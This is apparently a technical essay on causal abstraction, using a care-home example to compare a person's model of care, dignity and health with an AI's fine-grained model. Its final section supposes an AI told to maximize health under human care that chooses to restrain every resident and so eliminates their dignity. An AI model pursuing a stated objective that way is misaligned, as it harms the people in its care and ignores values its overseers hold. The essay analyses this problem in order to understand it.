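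A second fine model might cover the coarse variables that the first one misses. In the ecosystem example, the two partial maps together cover all four. The paper estimates the joint distribution of deer and squirrels from 2,000 simulated observations of the hunting model and 4,000 of the predator model. The estimate's divergence from the true distribution was 0.34 and 0.77 for the separate datasets and 0.22 for the combined one.

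But neither dataset records humans and predators together. The paper estimates their joint distribution by filling in the missing values from similar records, so the answer depends partly on the method used. A second model would help with dignity only if it contained a definite counterpart. If dignity has rival counterparts, a second model might contain the same rivals.

### A stricter rule about arrows

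*On the Equivalence of Causal Models* (Otsuka and Saigo, 2022) also allows unreached coarse variables, but requires every direct arrow in the fine model to correspond to a direct arrow in the coarse one. The care home's human model can meet this requirement for arrows from task records to medical readings because it has a direct arrow from A to H.

Suppose instead that the person believes care affects health only through dignity, so the human model has only the arrows A→D and D→H. An embedding is still possible, because the path through D is a mediated adjacency. Otsuka and Saigo's rule forbids this embedding, because a direct arrow in the AI model would correspond to two arrows with an unmapped variable between them.

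The care home example shows why we might want to forbid it. If we keep the person's dignity rates of 80% and 30%, exactly one model of this kind matches the AI model's predictions of 56% and 69%. In that model, 76.8% of residents without dignity are in good health, but only 50.8% of residents with it. Securing dignity for everyone under human care would then lower the share in good health from 56% to about 51%. The embedding error is zero, but the human model now implies that dignity is bad for residents' health. This happens because machine care improves health while reducing dignity, and in this model care can affect health only through dignity.

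Otsuka and Saigo argue more generally that two models of the same system must at least capture the same cause-effect relationships. Their definition compares the models link by link, so models that satisfy it also agree about interventions, without anyone having to choose a list of allowed interventions.

Beckers (2020) gives an argument for the looser rule in *Equivalent Causal Models*, which compares models only on the variables they share. Suppose one model has the equation E = C, and another has D = C and E = D. They agree completely about C and E, although the second has an extra step. Beckers thinks the number of steps can't be essential, because we can presumably always find another variable along an arrow by looking more closely. An arrow in the AI model is direct only relative to the variables that model includes.

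The strict rule also excludes some ordinary simplifications. Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, object that it prevents reducing the chain A→B→C to A→C and fits poorly with grouping variables into clusters. If one task record affects another and both belong to the cluster for A, the rule would require an arrow from A to itself. Otsuka and Saigo's definition also maps every fine variable to some coarse one, so the laundry schedule would have to be part of care, health or dignity. Lorenz and Tull consider this definition most suitable for models that are "equivalent" rather than for genuine abstraction.

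The strict definition also gives no useful meaning to interventions on unmapped variables. Otsuka and Saigo translate a coarse intervention into an intervention on the fine counterparts of the same variables. Dignity has no fine counterparts, so an intervention that secures it translates into doing nothing, which would be correct only if dignity had no effect on health.

The looser rule seems better for deciding whether the two models agree about A and H, the only comparison that Beckers's argument supports. If the person also wants to rely on the human model's account of how care affects health, it makes sense to add Otsuka and Saigo's rule for the arrows between relevant variables, an option that *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* mentions. Adding this rule would exclude the model in which dignity harms health. We still couldn't use it to determine what dignity does, because all three models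 in the table above have a direct arrow from A to H and so satisfy the stricter rule.

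## Removing the unmapped variables from the human's model

The partial map gives dignity (D) no counterpart in the AI model, but the human model's equation for health still takes D as an input. To compare the two models, we need a version of the human model that contains only the variables for who gives care (A) and health (H). Marginalization is the standard way to build one.

Marginalizing a causal model means replacing it with a smaller model that contains only some of its variables. This marginal model must give the remaining variables the same joint distribution as the original, both when nobody intervenes and after every intervention on those variables. In ordinary statistics, marginalizing means adding up probabilities over an unwanted variable, which preserves the distribution when nobody intervenes but doesn't determine the distributions after interventions.

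Geiger and colleagues show that we can break a constructive abstraction down into marginalization, variable merging, and value merging. Marginalization in an abstraction discards detail from the fine model. We instead apply it to the coarse model, to remove a variable that has no counterpart in the fine model.

### Marginalizing, deleting, fixing and conditioning

The simplest way to get rid of D would be to delete it, by crossing out its equation. But H's equation would then have an input with no value, and the chance of good health would depend on what we put there:

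| What we do about dignity | Good health, human care | Good health, machine care | Gain from machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginalize | 56% | 69% | 13 points |
| Fix D=0 for everyone | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Fix D=1 for everyone | 60% | 90% | 30 points |
| Give everyone an 80% chance of D=1 | 56% | 84% | 28 points |
| Condition on D=1 | 60% | 90% | 30 points |

In the human model, machine care reduces dignity, and the loss of dignity harms health. Fixing D cuts the arrow from care to dignity, so every way of fixing D leaves out this harm and overstates what machines do for health. Marginalizing over D keeps the harm, because D still depends on A even though D is no longer a variable in the model.

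Conditioning on D=1 means looking only at residents who keep their dignity. They are 80% of residents under human care but only 30% under machine care, so the comparison leaves out most of the people whom machines would affect. Conditioning gives the same figures as fixing D=1 only because, once we set A, nothing else in the human model influences both D and H.

### Substituting one equation into another

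In a model without feedback, we can marginalize by substitution. Let U_D and U_H be the independent random draws that help determine dignity and health. The human model then has the equations

D = f_D(A, U_D) and H = f_H(A, D, U_H).

Wherever D appears in another variable's equation, we write f_D(A, U_D) in its place. We then discard D's own equation. This leaves

H = f_H(A, f_D(A, U_D), U_H).

The new equation has A as its only cause, and its noise is now the pair (U_D, U_H). It gives the same chances of good health as the full human model, with P(H=1 | do(A=0)) = 0.56 and P(H=1 | do(A=1)) = 0.69.

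Every variable in the marginal model has a counterpart in the AI model, so the standard definitions of abstraction apply again. A partial map onto the human model can therefore be an ordinary abstraction onto its marginal model.

Substitution can produce a relationship that isn't apparent from either original equation. In an example from *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026), X and U are fair coins. Z equals 1 when X and U differ, and Y equals 1 when Z and U differ. If we fix Z, Y is a coin toss that X cannot influence. If we instead marginalize Z by substituting its equation into Y's, U cancels out and Y always equals X. Someone who fixed Z when they meant to marginalize it would wrongly conclude that X has no effect on Y.

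### Chains, common causes and common effects

The result of removing a variable depends on its place in the graph. If the variable lies between a cause and an effect in a chain, removing it joins the two directly. Lee and Bareinboim (2019), in *Structural Causal Bandits with Non-Manipulable Variables*, study how to choose interventions when some variables cannot be set. In one of their examples, diet affects cholesterol, which affects heart failure. If doctors could set cholesterol directly, the best cholesterol setting would always be at least as good as the best diet. They can't, so changing the diet may be the best option. Lee and Bareinboim show that we can find the interventions that might be best by removing cholesterol and analysing the smaller graph, in which diet affects heart failure directly.

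Removing a common cause is more complicated. Suppose Z is a fair coin, and X and Y both copy it, so X = Z and Y = Z. If we observe X=1, then Y is certainly 1. If we set X=1, Y still copies the coin:

P(Y=1 | X=1) = 1, but P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.5.

After we remove Z, no model in which X and Y have independent noise can reproduce both figures. Without an arrow between X and Y, both probabilities would be 0.5. With an arrow from X to Y, observing X=1 and setting X=1 would give the same probability that Y=1. With an arrow from Y to X, observing X=1 could make Y=1 certain, but setting Y would then change X, which doesn't happen in the original model. The marginal model therefore needs correlated noise. In this example, X and Y both equal the same random draw, and neither affects the other.

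Removing dignity (D) would leave correlated noise if it affected two of the remaining variables. Suppose the human model also recorded whether residents join group activities, and that 75% of those who keep their dignity join, compared with 25% of the others. Under human care, about 58% of those who join would be in good health, compared with 51% of those who do not. But if we made everyone join, the share in good health would stay at 56%. Without D, the person's model would have no variable to explain the correlation between activities and health.

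A common effect is the easiest kind of variable to remove. Suppose X and Y are independent fair coins, and Z equals 1 when they match. Marginalizing over Z removes it and leaves X and Y independent, whereas conditioning on Z=1 would make them always match.

### Latent projection

Latent projection gives the graph of the marginal model directly, without the equations. It uses double-headed arrows for shared noise. *Multi-Objective Causal Bandits* (2026) states its two rules, which amount to the following:

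- Draw an arrow from X to Y if the original graph has one, or if a path of arrows leads from X to Y and every variable in between has been removed.
- Draw a double-headed arrow between X and Y if the original graph has one, or if the same source of noise reaches both along paths of arrows on which every variable in between has been removed.

In the care home, the first rule keeps the arrow from A to H, which now represents both the direct effect of care and its effect through dignity. The second rule adds nothing, because D's noise affects only H.

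The second rule would matter if the person thought that homes short of money tend to buy machines and to neglect residents' dignity. If the human model had no variable for money, it would contain a double-headed arrow between A and D. If we then removed D, the shortage of money would still affect A directly and H through dignity, so the marginal model would have a double-headed arrow between A and H. We could then no longer find the effect of machine care on health by comparing existing homes.

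The rules show which effects are possible. *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (Bongers, Peters and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which X's direct effect on Y cancels its effect through Z. Z copies X, and Y equals X − Z. Latent projection removes Z and draws an arrow from X to Y, but substituting X for Z gives Y = 0, so X has no effect on Y.

Lee and Bareinboim prove that substitution turns every model of the original graph into a model of the projected graph with the same distributions over the remaining variables under every intervention on them. They also prove the converse, that every model of the projected graph comes from some model of the original graph. As in the embedding theorem, the proof makes the removed variable record all its inputs.

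We can't recover the original variable from the marginal model. For example, the three human models compared earlier all have the same marginal model. But a yes-or-no variable such as D can hold only limited information, so some marginal models of the care home don't come from any model with a yes-or-no D.

### When removal is an exact transformation

Rubenstein and colleagues prove two theorems about removing variables. In both, the smaller model is an exact transformation of the larger one, so the two models agree for every intervention on the list.

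Theorem 9 lets us delete a childless variable, meaning one that appears in no other variable's equation. The original model can still allow interventions on it, because the map between interventions drops any mention of the deleted variable. If dignity affected nothing else in the human model, "use human carers and secure dignity" would become "use human carers", and every prediction about health would still be right.

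The premise is necessary because deleting a variable with children leaves the children's equations incomplete. Even if we repaired those equations by substitution, we couldn't drop interventions on the variable. If do(A=0, D=1) became do(A=0), the marginal model would predict good health for 56% of residents instead of 60%.

Theorem 10 covers variables that have children, provided that the model has no cycles and no intervention on the list sets those variables. We use substitution and leave the list of interventions unchanged. Dignity affects health in the human model, so Theorem 10 is the one that applies to the care home, but only if we first take do(D=0) and do(D=1) off the list. An intervention on D would replace the equation we substituted into H, and the marginal model could not represent that change.

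The no-cycles premise ensures that the substitution ends. It means that D's equation depends only on noise and on variables that D does not influence, so substituting it into H's equation removes D and leaves H as a function of its causes. If the model had a cycle, H could end up on both sides of its own equation.

Theorem 10 also relies on a definition of a causal model that allows correlated noise terms. Rubenstein and colleagues point out that the theorem would fail under the more common definition, which requires independent noise terms, because removing a common cause generally leaves its children with dependent noise, as in the coin example.

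A scientist can apply the theorems one after another to drop a system's downstream effects, skip intermediate steps and treat upstream causes as noise, and the resulting model is still an exact transformation of the original.

### Models with feedback

We can sometimes marginalize variables even when they form a feedback loop. Bongers and colleagues show that we can remove a group of variables if their equations have exactly one solution for every setting of the other variables and the noise, except on a set of noise values with probability zero. We can then treat the group as a black box that turns each input into one output. In one of their examples, X equals half of Y, and Y equals X plus some noise N. These equations form a loop, but their only solution is X = N and Y = 2N, so we can remove both variables.

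Removal can fail when a loop has several solutions. Bongers and colleagues give an example with three variables, where X is random, Y copies Z, and Z satisfies

Z = Z − Z² + X².

This simplifies to Z² = X². If we set X to 3, Y can be either 3 or −3. A marginal model would need an equation that gives Y from X and the noise, but an equation gives only one value for each input, so no model of X and Y alone can represent both possibilities.

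Removing a variable can also fail because there is no solution. Suppose Z must equal Z + X + Y, which is possible only if X + Y = 0. If we set X and Y to 1, the original model has no solution, but any model containing only X and Y would have one, since we have just given both variables a value.

A care home could easily contain feedback. Losing dignity may harm a resident's health, and a resident in poor health needs more intimate help, which may further reduce their dignity. In an extreme version, health alone determines whether residents keep their dignity (D = H), and dignity alone determines whether they are in good health (H = D). Substituting the first equation into the second removes D but leaves H = H, which is true of both healthy and unhealthy residents. The marginal model exists but, like the original, predicts nothing about health.

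We can often avoid the problem by giving each variable a date. If dignity this month affects health next month, and health next month affects dignity the month after, the graph has no cycles and Theorem 10 applies. But this makes the human model larger, because it now has an unmapped dignity variable for every month.

### Which claims survive

Every claim about interventions on the remaining variables still holds after we remove the unmapped ones. Bongers and colleagues prove this by showing that we can marginalize and intervene in either order. Setting A=1 in the human's model and then removing D gives the same result as removing D first and then setting A=1.

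Substitution also preserves counterfactual claims about the remaining variables. These claims concern what would have happened to the same person under different circumstances, so they depend on the noise as well as the probabilities. For example, we can ask what share of the residents in good health under human care would also have been in good health under machine care. In the human model, all of them would, because a resident is in good health when U_H is below a threshold that depends on care and dignity, and no resident's threshold falls when machine care replaces human care. Substitution keeps both noise draws, so the share is the same in the marginal model.

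We could instead build a two-variable model from the figures of 56% and 69% alone, with a separate random draw for each kind of care. It would give the same results as the human model for every intervention on care. But it would imply that only 69% of the residents who are healthy under human care would have been healthy under machine care. Matching the results of interventions is therefore not enough to preserve counterfactuals, and anyone who wants to know whom a change would harm needs the model that substitution produces.

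The marginal model can't express claims that mention dignity, even when they are also about health. These include how much of the effect of care on health passes through dignity, and what would happen to health if dignity were secured. The marginal model also leaves out what dignity indicates about an individual's health. For a resident in poor health under human care, the human model gives a 28% chance of good health under machine care if she kept her dignity under human care, and a 33% chance if she did not. The marginal model gives about 30% for every such resident.

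Giving up do(D=1) can lose useful information, even though nobody can set dignity directly. Pearl (2019), in *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, argues that interventions on variables nobody can manipulate, such as obesity or cholesterol level, are useful because they carry information about the effects of things we can manipulate. The care home supports this view. In the human model, keeping dignity raises the chance of good health under machine care from 60% to 90%. Suppose a training programme would raise the share of residents under machine care who keep their dignity from 30% to 60%, and would affect health in no other way. We can then predict, without trying the programme, that the share in good health would rise by 0.3 × 30 = 9 percentage points. This prediction is only as definite as dignity itself, but if dignity has a counterpart that the search missed, removing D discards useful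 knowledge.

### The dignity rate inside the health equation

The marginal model would miss the effect of the same training programme, because its equation for H contains the human model's equation for D, including the assumption that 30% of residents keep their dignity under machine care. After the programme, the true share in good health would be 78%, but the marginal model would still predict 69%.

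We would update only the equation for dignity in the original model, but in the marginal model we would have to change the equation for health, even though the programme didn't change how care and dignity affect residents' health. Someone with only the marginal model would see that its health prediction was off by 9 points but couldn't tell why. The same problem arises if we apply the marginal model to another home where machines treat residents differently.

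Some conclusions avoid this problem. Geiger and colleagues connect marginalization with what philosophers of science call insensitivity, meaning that a cause reliably has its effect even when background conditions change. If a share p of residents keep their dignity, the share in good health is 0.4 + 0.2p under human care and 0.6 + 0.3p under machine care. The first is at most 60% and the second is at least 60%, so machine care is at least as good for health whatever the dignity rates are. It is better by exactly 13 points only for some combinations of rates, such as the original 80% and 30%.

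We could calculate these limits because we still had the original human model. It therefore makes sense to keep that model after deriving the marginal one, and to check which conclusions depend on the removed equation.

### Valued variables with no effects

The things people value for their own sake often affect nothing else in the model. Under Theorem 9, such childless variables are the safest kind to remove. Suppose the person believes that dignity has no effect on health but values it as much as before. Deleting D then leaves every prediction about care and health correct. However, dignity still accounts for 8 of the 13.6 points of expected utility under human care, and the marginal model has no variable to assign those points to.

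Adding the person's utility to the human model, as a variable that depends on H and D, would protect dignity only if utility had a counterpart in the AI model. Theorem 9 would not allow us to delete dignity while it had utility as a child. But if utility had no counterpart, we would have to remove it too. Theorem 9 would allow this because utility would have no children, and dignity would then be childless again.

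## When an intervention on a mapped variable is well defined

Marginalizing out dignity (D), which has no counterpart in the AI model, leaves a human model that contains only who gives care (A) and health (H), which both have counterparts. These counterparts do not guarantee that do(A=0), "use human carers", has a definite meaning, because a huge number of different task schedules in the AI model count as human care. Each schedule is a realization of A=0, meaning one of the fine-grained ways to carry out the coarse intervention.

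The argument that do(A=0) keeps its meaning needs three premises:

- No direct intervention: nobody intervenes on the unmapped variables.
- Abstract invariance: all realizations of a mapped value have the same effects on the other mapped variables.
- No side routes: no realization changes an unmapped variable in a way that the human model leaves out.

If nobody intervenes on dignity, Theorem 10 lets us remove it from the human model. If there are no side routes, 80% of residents keep their dignity under human care, as the marginal model's equation for health assumes. If abstract invariance holds, it doesn't matter which schedule the home uses. Under these conditions, the human model's figure of 56% in good health is a prediction about every realization of A=0, and we can check it against the AI model.

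### Leaving dignity alone

Leaving do(D=0) and do(D=1), the interventions on dignity, off the list of allowed interventions only limits which questions we use the model to answer. A manager could still start a dignity training programme, and the marginal model would not include its effect.

It is also unclear what would count as an intervention on dignity in the AI model. The person might say that dignity changes between a schedule where staff knock before entering a room and one where they don't, but both count as ways of providing human care under the map. The premise is therefore easy to satisfy only because the difficult cases now count as possible side routes.

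### Abstract invariance and cholesterol

Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, state the abstract invariance condition formally. Let v₁ and v₂ be two states of the fine model that τ maps to the same coarse state. For every setting u of the noise and every coarse variable i, the condition requires

τᵢ(fᵢ(v₁, u)) = τᵢ(fᵢ(v₂, u)),

where fᵢ stands for the fine equations that determine i's cluster. In other words, if we feed either state into the fine equations and then coarsen the result, we get the same answer.

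The condition must hold for every setting of the noise, so it is stricter than requiring equal probabilities. Suppose two schedules each leave 56% of residents in good health, but not the same residents. The schedules violate the condition because some residents are healthy under one and ill under the other. Equal probabilities are enough for claims about interventions alone, such as predictions of the share in good health under each schedule.

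Total cholesterol fails even this weaker test. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004), call an intervention ambiguous when it leaves open the values of the underlying causes. They give an example with invented figures:

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
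| High | High | High | 30% |

Setting total cholesterol to medium produces a risk of either 10% or 80%. In this example, 20% of people have high HDL and, independently, 40% have high LDL, so the risk in the whole population is between the two, at about 48%.

Spirtes and Scheines consider four ways to report the effect: give both possible risks, put a prior probability on the underlying values, say "can't tell", or give only one of the possible risks. They call the last option misleading. A randomized trial would report only one risk. If its drug raised HDL and kept LDL low, the trial would find a risk of 10%, and its data would not show that another drug could produce the same total cholesterol with a risk of 80%.

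Ambiguity can also mislead researchers who try to learn causes from data. In the example, HDL affects one further disease and LDL affects another. The two diseases are independent, but both are correlated with total cholesterol. A standard algorithm that assumes unambiguous interventions infers from this pattern that total cholesterol affects neither disease. But raising total cholesterol by raising HDL increases the chance of the first disease from 20% to 90%. If the algorithm allows for ambiguity, it can't determine whether total cholesterol affects either disease.

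An intervention can be ambiguous for one effect and not for another. In a second version of the example, the risk of heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, and is 10% when the total is low, 30% when it is medium and 80% when it is high. Setting total cholesterol to medium now gives a 30% risk of heart disease however it is done, but the chance of the HDL-related disease is still either 20% or 90%. Similarly, do(A=0) might have a definite effect on residents' weight and an ambiguous effect on how often they fall.

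### How often does abstract invariance hold?

One general reason to expect abstract invariance to fail is that it requires different fine states to have exactly equal effects. Spirtes and Scheines point out that the faithfulness assumption rules this out in their example, and they had to weaken the assumption to allow unambiguous interventions on total cholesterol.

But people have reasons for choosing the coarse variables they use. Physicists kept temperature partly because a gas heated to a given temperature behaves much the same however it was heated. There is less reason to expect such uniform effects in the care home. A function of the task records counts as the counterpart of "who gives care" because it matches a distinction the person makes, and the person may never have compared the effects of different schedules.

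*Phenomenological Causality* (2022) argues that the effects of changing an everyday coarse variable often depend so much on how the change is made that it is hard to find any valid consistency condition, "however weak it may be". In its example with four fine variables, X₁ affects Y₁ and Y₂ affects X₂. The coarse variables are the average of the two Xs and the average of the two Ys. Changing the X average through X₁ also changes the Y average, but changing it through X₂ does not. Changing the Y average through Y₂ also changes the X average. The direction of causation between the averages therefore depends on which fine variable we change.

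*Lost in Aggregation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about social science, where researchers often estimate the effect of an aggregate treatment. The same level of treatment can come from different combinations of its components. According to the paper, it is highly plausible that the required invariance fails in many studies that use instrumental variables, a method for estimating effects from outside influences on who gets the treatment.

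Xia and Bareinboim note that abstract invariance is difficult to verify because researchers rarely have the true fine model. For the care home, someone with access to the AI model could at least test it by simulating many schedules and comparing their predicted effects on health. But even with only 1,000 tasks and two ways of doing each, there would be about 10³⁰¹ schedules, so the test could cover only a tiny fraction of them.

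### Side routes and restrained care

A realization can also change something other than its target. Rubenstein and colleagues describe a room with two light bulbs. We can turn off the first bulb by flipping its switch or by removing the bulb, and the model treats both as the same intervention. Now suppose that one switch controls both bulbs. Flipping it would turn off the second bulb too, so we would have to remove the first bulb to intervene on it alone. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) rules out this kind of side effect by defining a fine-grained manipulation as one that changes the chosen variables without directly affecting any others.

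Suppose the care home can also provide restrained care, in which human carers strap residents into beds and chairs so that they can't fall. No resident keeps their dignity, and 70% are in good health. (This figure is invented, like the others, and real restraint can do serious harm.) Humans still perform every task, so the map assigns this schedule to A=0.

| Type of care | Value of A | Dignity kept | Good health |
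|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human care | 0 | 80% | 56% |
| Restrained human care | 0 | 0% | 70% |
| Machine care | 1 | 30% | 69% |

The intervention do(A=0) now leaves either 56% or 70% of residents in good health, depending on how it is realized. The percentage under machine care is between the two, so whether machine care is better for health than human care also depends on the realization.

The human model can't represent restrained care by any combination of A and D. With A=0 and D=0, it predicts good health for 40% of residents. Even if everyone kept their dignity, it would predict only 60%. Besides removing dignity, restraint must therefore affect health in some way that the human model leaves out.

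This side route violates abstract invariance in the AI model, because two schedules with A=0 have different effects on health. But a side route doesn't always violate it. Suppose restraint prevented falls but weakened residents' muscles, and 56% were still in good health. Every realization of A=0 would then give the same result for health, and the two models would agree exactly on the mapped variables. Yet 0% of residents under restrained care would keep their dignity, instead of 80%. We therefore can't rule out side routes by checking only the mapped variables.

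### Variables that cannot be set separately

A side route is unavoidable when two coarse variables share some of their fine variables. Beckers and Halpern give the example of a grid of 100 by 100 pixels, each black or white. One coarse variable counts the black pixels in the upper half, and the other counts those in the left half. Both halves include the upper-left quarter, which has 2,500 pixels. Blackening the whole upper half raises its count to 5,000 and forces the left half's count to be at least 2,500.

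We can set both counts together, as long as they differ by no more than 2,500. But we can't change the pixels in a way that sets one count and leaves the other free to take any value. The coarse model therefore appears to allow separate interventions that the fine model doesn't. Beckers and Halpern repair the abstraction by replacing both variables with a single count of the black pixels in the combined region. We can set this count however we like, but we lose the separate counts for the two halves.

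Dignity and "who gives care" may overlap in the same way. If dignity consists partly of whether staff knock and how long residents wait, it depends on the same task records that determine A. Choosing a complete schedule of human care would then also determine much of residents' dignity. The human model's figure of 80% would largely describe how often the usual schedules of human care happen to respect dignity, rather than a fixed response to human care.

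### Turning an intervention into a distribution

Xia and Bareinboim offer a repair for cases where realizations have different effects. Their projected abstraction treats a coarse intervention as a probability distribution over its realizations. If a coarse variable X has the direct causes Z, then setting X to x′ means choosing each fine value x with probability

P(x | τ(x) = x′, Z).

Each realization gets the share it normally has among cases with the same coarse value and the same direct causes.

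In their main example, two insurance companies offer three plans:

| Plan | Price | Claims approved | Offered by company 1 | Offered by company 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cheap | 90% | 40% | 10% |
| 2 | Cheap | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| 3 | Expensive | 90% | 50% | 50% |

A data scientist records only whether a plan is cheap or expensive. The effect of giving somebody a cheap plan is then ambiguous, since the chance of approval could be 0.9 or 0.1. At company 1, though, 80% of cheap plans are plan 1, and at company 2 only 20% are. The repair therefore gives

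company 1: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74
company 2: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.

The overall effect depends on how common each company is. Xia and Bareinboim first give the companies equal weight, which makes the overall chance of approval 0.5 × 0.74 + 0.5 × 0.26 = 0.50. They later calculate it with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and get 0.596. The inconsistency does not affect the method.

The repair extends marginalization, which removes a whole variable. A projected abstraction splits the plan into an observed part (its price) and an unobserved part (which of the cheap plans it is). It keeps the price as a variable and turns the unobserved part into noise in the equation for approval.

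The same method would give a single risk for medium cholesterol. In Spirtes and Scheines's example, about 73% of people with medium cholesterol have high LDL and 27% have high HDL. The method would therefore assign a risk of about 61% to setting total cholesterol to medium, although neither realization produces that risk.

### The extra arrows

The detail that a projected abstraction turns into noise can create new connections between variables. In the fine insurance model, the company affects approval only through the plan. In the coarse model, fixing the price still leaves a 74% chance of approval at one company and 26% at the other, so the model needs an arrow from company to approval. Xia and Bareinboim give three rules for a coarse variable X that violates abstract invariance and affects Y:

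- If Z affects X, add an arrow from Z to Y. This is the insurance case, in which Z helps determine which realization of X occurs.
- If Z and X share hidden noise, add double-headed arrows between Z and Y and between X and Y. The shared noise may also influence the choice of realization, which affects Y.
- If X also affects Z, add a double-headed arrow between Z and Y, because both depend on the same choice of realization.

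We apply the rules repeatedly, since adding one arrow may require adding others. Xia and Bareinboim prove that the resulting graph contains exactly the arrows needed for the coarse variables in general.

The last rule describes what restrained care does to the human model, where A affects both D and H. Suppose 10% of residents with human carers receive restrained care. Then, across all residents with human carers, about 51% of those who lack dignity are in good health, compared with 40% of those who lack it under ordinary care. Of those who keep their dignity, 60% are in good health. Keeping dignity therefore appears to raise the chance of good health by about 9 percentage points, whereas under ordinary care it raises it by 20. The double-headed arrow between dignity and health means that we shouldn't read the smaller figure as the effect of dignity.

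### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Xia and Bareinboim give an algorithm that builds a projected abstraction from a complete fine model and a map. Their Theorem 1 shows that, even when abstract invariance fails, the result agrees with the fine model on every question about the coarse variables, including interventions and counterfactuals.

The two models agree because a coarse intervention means the same distribution over realizations in both. The theorem doesn't show that this distribution is what somebody meant by "give her a cheap plan", or that anyone who carries out the intervention will choose realizations according to it.

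Xia and Bareinboim compare several other interpretations. We could pick one realization, or use the lowest or highest possible probability of the outcome, but they consider these choices arbitrary and extreme. Weighting all realizations equally ignores the fact that some are much more common than others. We could also use whichever realization would have occurred anyway, so that a care home already using restraint would continue to use it. But a home that would have used machines has no usual form of human care to continue. This option also makes the choice of realization depend on unobserved noise, which would add confounding.

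Even the usual proportions can be difficult to define. In another example, researchers record each person's hospital instead of the insurance company, which influences both the hospital and the plan. The hospital doesn't cause the plan, so a rule that uses only direct causes would give the same answer for both hospitals. But the right answers differ because the hospital is evidence about the company. Xia and Bareinboim therefore extend the rule to include the hidden factors that a variable shares with others.

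### Two experiments with images

In their first experiment, Xia and Bareinboim tested whether the extra arrows matter in practice. They used images of handwritten digits, coloured red or blue and shaded light or dark. Odd digits were red 90% of the time, and even digits were blue 90% of the time. Blue images were light 70% of the time, and red images were dark 70% of the time. Each image had a label for whether it was red, which was wrong 10% of the time.

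The coarse model kept the digit and the label but recorded only whether the image was light or dark. The researchers asked how likely the label is to be "red" if we make the image of a 0 light. The coarse model omits colour, so we have to infer the likely colour from the digit. The stated probabilities give about 14% for a 0, but about 74% for an odd digit.

The experiment compared three neural causal models, one trained on the full images and two on the coarse variables. One of the coarse models had an extra arrow, from digit to label. Over ten trials, the errors of that model and the full-image model fell as the amount of data grew. The coarse model without the arrow couldn't learn the right answer. The one with the arrow had a lower error than the full-image model, which had far more detail to learn.

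In the second experiment, they tested whether a model could generate detailed images from a very coarse representation. Each digit had its own usual colour, which it took 90% of the time. For example, zeros were usually red and fives were usually cyan. The models had to produce three kinds of image:

- images in which the digit happens to be 0, which are mostly red
- images in which we set the digit to 0, which should have many colours
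- images of what a 5 would have looked like if it had been a 0, which should mostly be cyan zeros

A non-causal image generator could produce only the first kind. An earlier causal method produced all three reasonably well when it stored each image as 16 numbers, but failed when it stored each image as a single yes-or-no value. The new method succeeded with a single yes-or-no value because it drew the missing details at random from the distribution that the theory prescribes. In a further test with 1 to 256 bits per image, the new method's images were good at every size, while the earlier method's images improved as the size grew.

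The experiments used simple images whose causal structure the researchers already knew, and they support using the new method to predict what typically happens. The method substitutes typical details for the ones the coarse representation lost, rather than recovering the originals. This works only if the intervention lets those details vary as usual.

### When an optimizer chooses the realization

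An AI that runs a care home would not let the details of care vary as usual. If 10% of residents with human carers receive restrained care, the projected abstraction predicts that do(A=0) will leave 57.4% of residents in good health and 72% with their dignity. Suppose we tell an AI to use human carers and make as many residents healthy as possible. If it compares only the two kinds of human care, it will choose restraint for everyone. Then 70% of residents will be in good health and none will have their dignity, an outcome the person values at only 7 points.

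The prediction fails because the usual proportions come from homes where people chose the schedules. Most of those people had reasons to avoid restraint, even if they never wrote them down. An AI that selects schedules only for their effect on health has no such reasons, so it may choose a realization that was rare or that nobody has ever used. The errors will also tend to go in one direction, because the AI picks schedules with unusually good health results.

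Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues (2024) show in *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding* that the choice of realization can make an unconfounded relation between coarse variables confounded, or the reverse. They also show that we can treat coarse variables as causes under natural macro interventions, which leave the fine states distributed as they are when nobody intervenes. An AI that plans every task to maximize health violates this condition, whereas a manager who hires human carers and lets them work as usual comes close to meeting it.

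We could instead use the distribution of schedules that this AI would choose. Xia and Bareinboim accept that some applications may need a different distribution from theirs. If we knew that the AI would choose restraint, do(A=0) would leave 70% in good health. But the meaning of the intervention would depend on who carries it out and what they want, and we would have to predict the AI's choice before we could say what "use human carers" does.

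### Restricting, refining and reporting a range

We could restore a single meaning by restricting the allowed interventions. Beckers and Halpern do this for an object in the Earth's gravity. Their fine model contains the object's speed, height and mass, and their coarse model contains its kinetic and potential energy. Setting the mass alone changes both energies but doesn't fix the value of either, so it doesn't translate into any intervention on the coarse model. They repair the abstraction by allowing only interventions that set speed, height and mass together.

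For the care home, we could forbid restrained care, and do(A=0) would again mean good health for 56% of residents. This works for a practice we can describe in the AI model's variables, such as strapping residents into chairs. But an AI might find other schedules with the same drawback, such as sedating residents or locking their doors. We want to forbid any schedule that improves health but reduces dignity, and we can't state this rule in the AI model because dignity has no counterpart there. We could allow only schedules that homes already use, but this would also exclude better forms of care that nobody has tried.

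A second reply is to refine A into a variable with three values: ordinary human care, restrained human care and machine care. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* gives a systematic way to do this by grouping fine states with the same effects into causal classes. The result is the most compressed variable that keeps all the information about a chosen effect. Xia and Bareinboim also describe an earlier theorem that makes these classes easier to learn. It shows that fine states which predict the same outcomes in observational data almost always have the same effects under intervention. But observational data can't help classify schedules that nobody has used.

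Refinement also depends on which effects we choose. If we group schedules by their effect on health, restrained care and machine care are only one percentage point apart. If the figures were equal, both would belong to the same class, even though 30% of residents keep their dignity under one and nobody does under the other. If we require the schedules in each class to match exactly on many effects, we may need so many classes that the coarse model becomes almost as detailed as the AI model. The person would then have definite interventions but might no longer recognize them as choices between human carers and machines.

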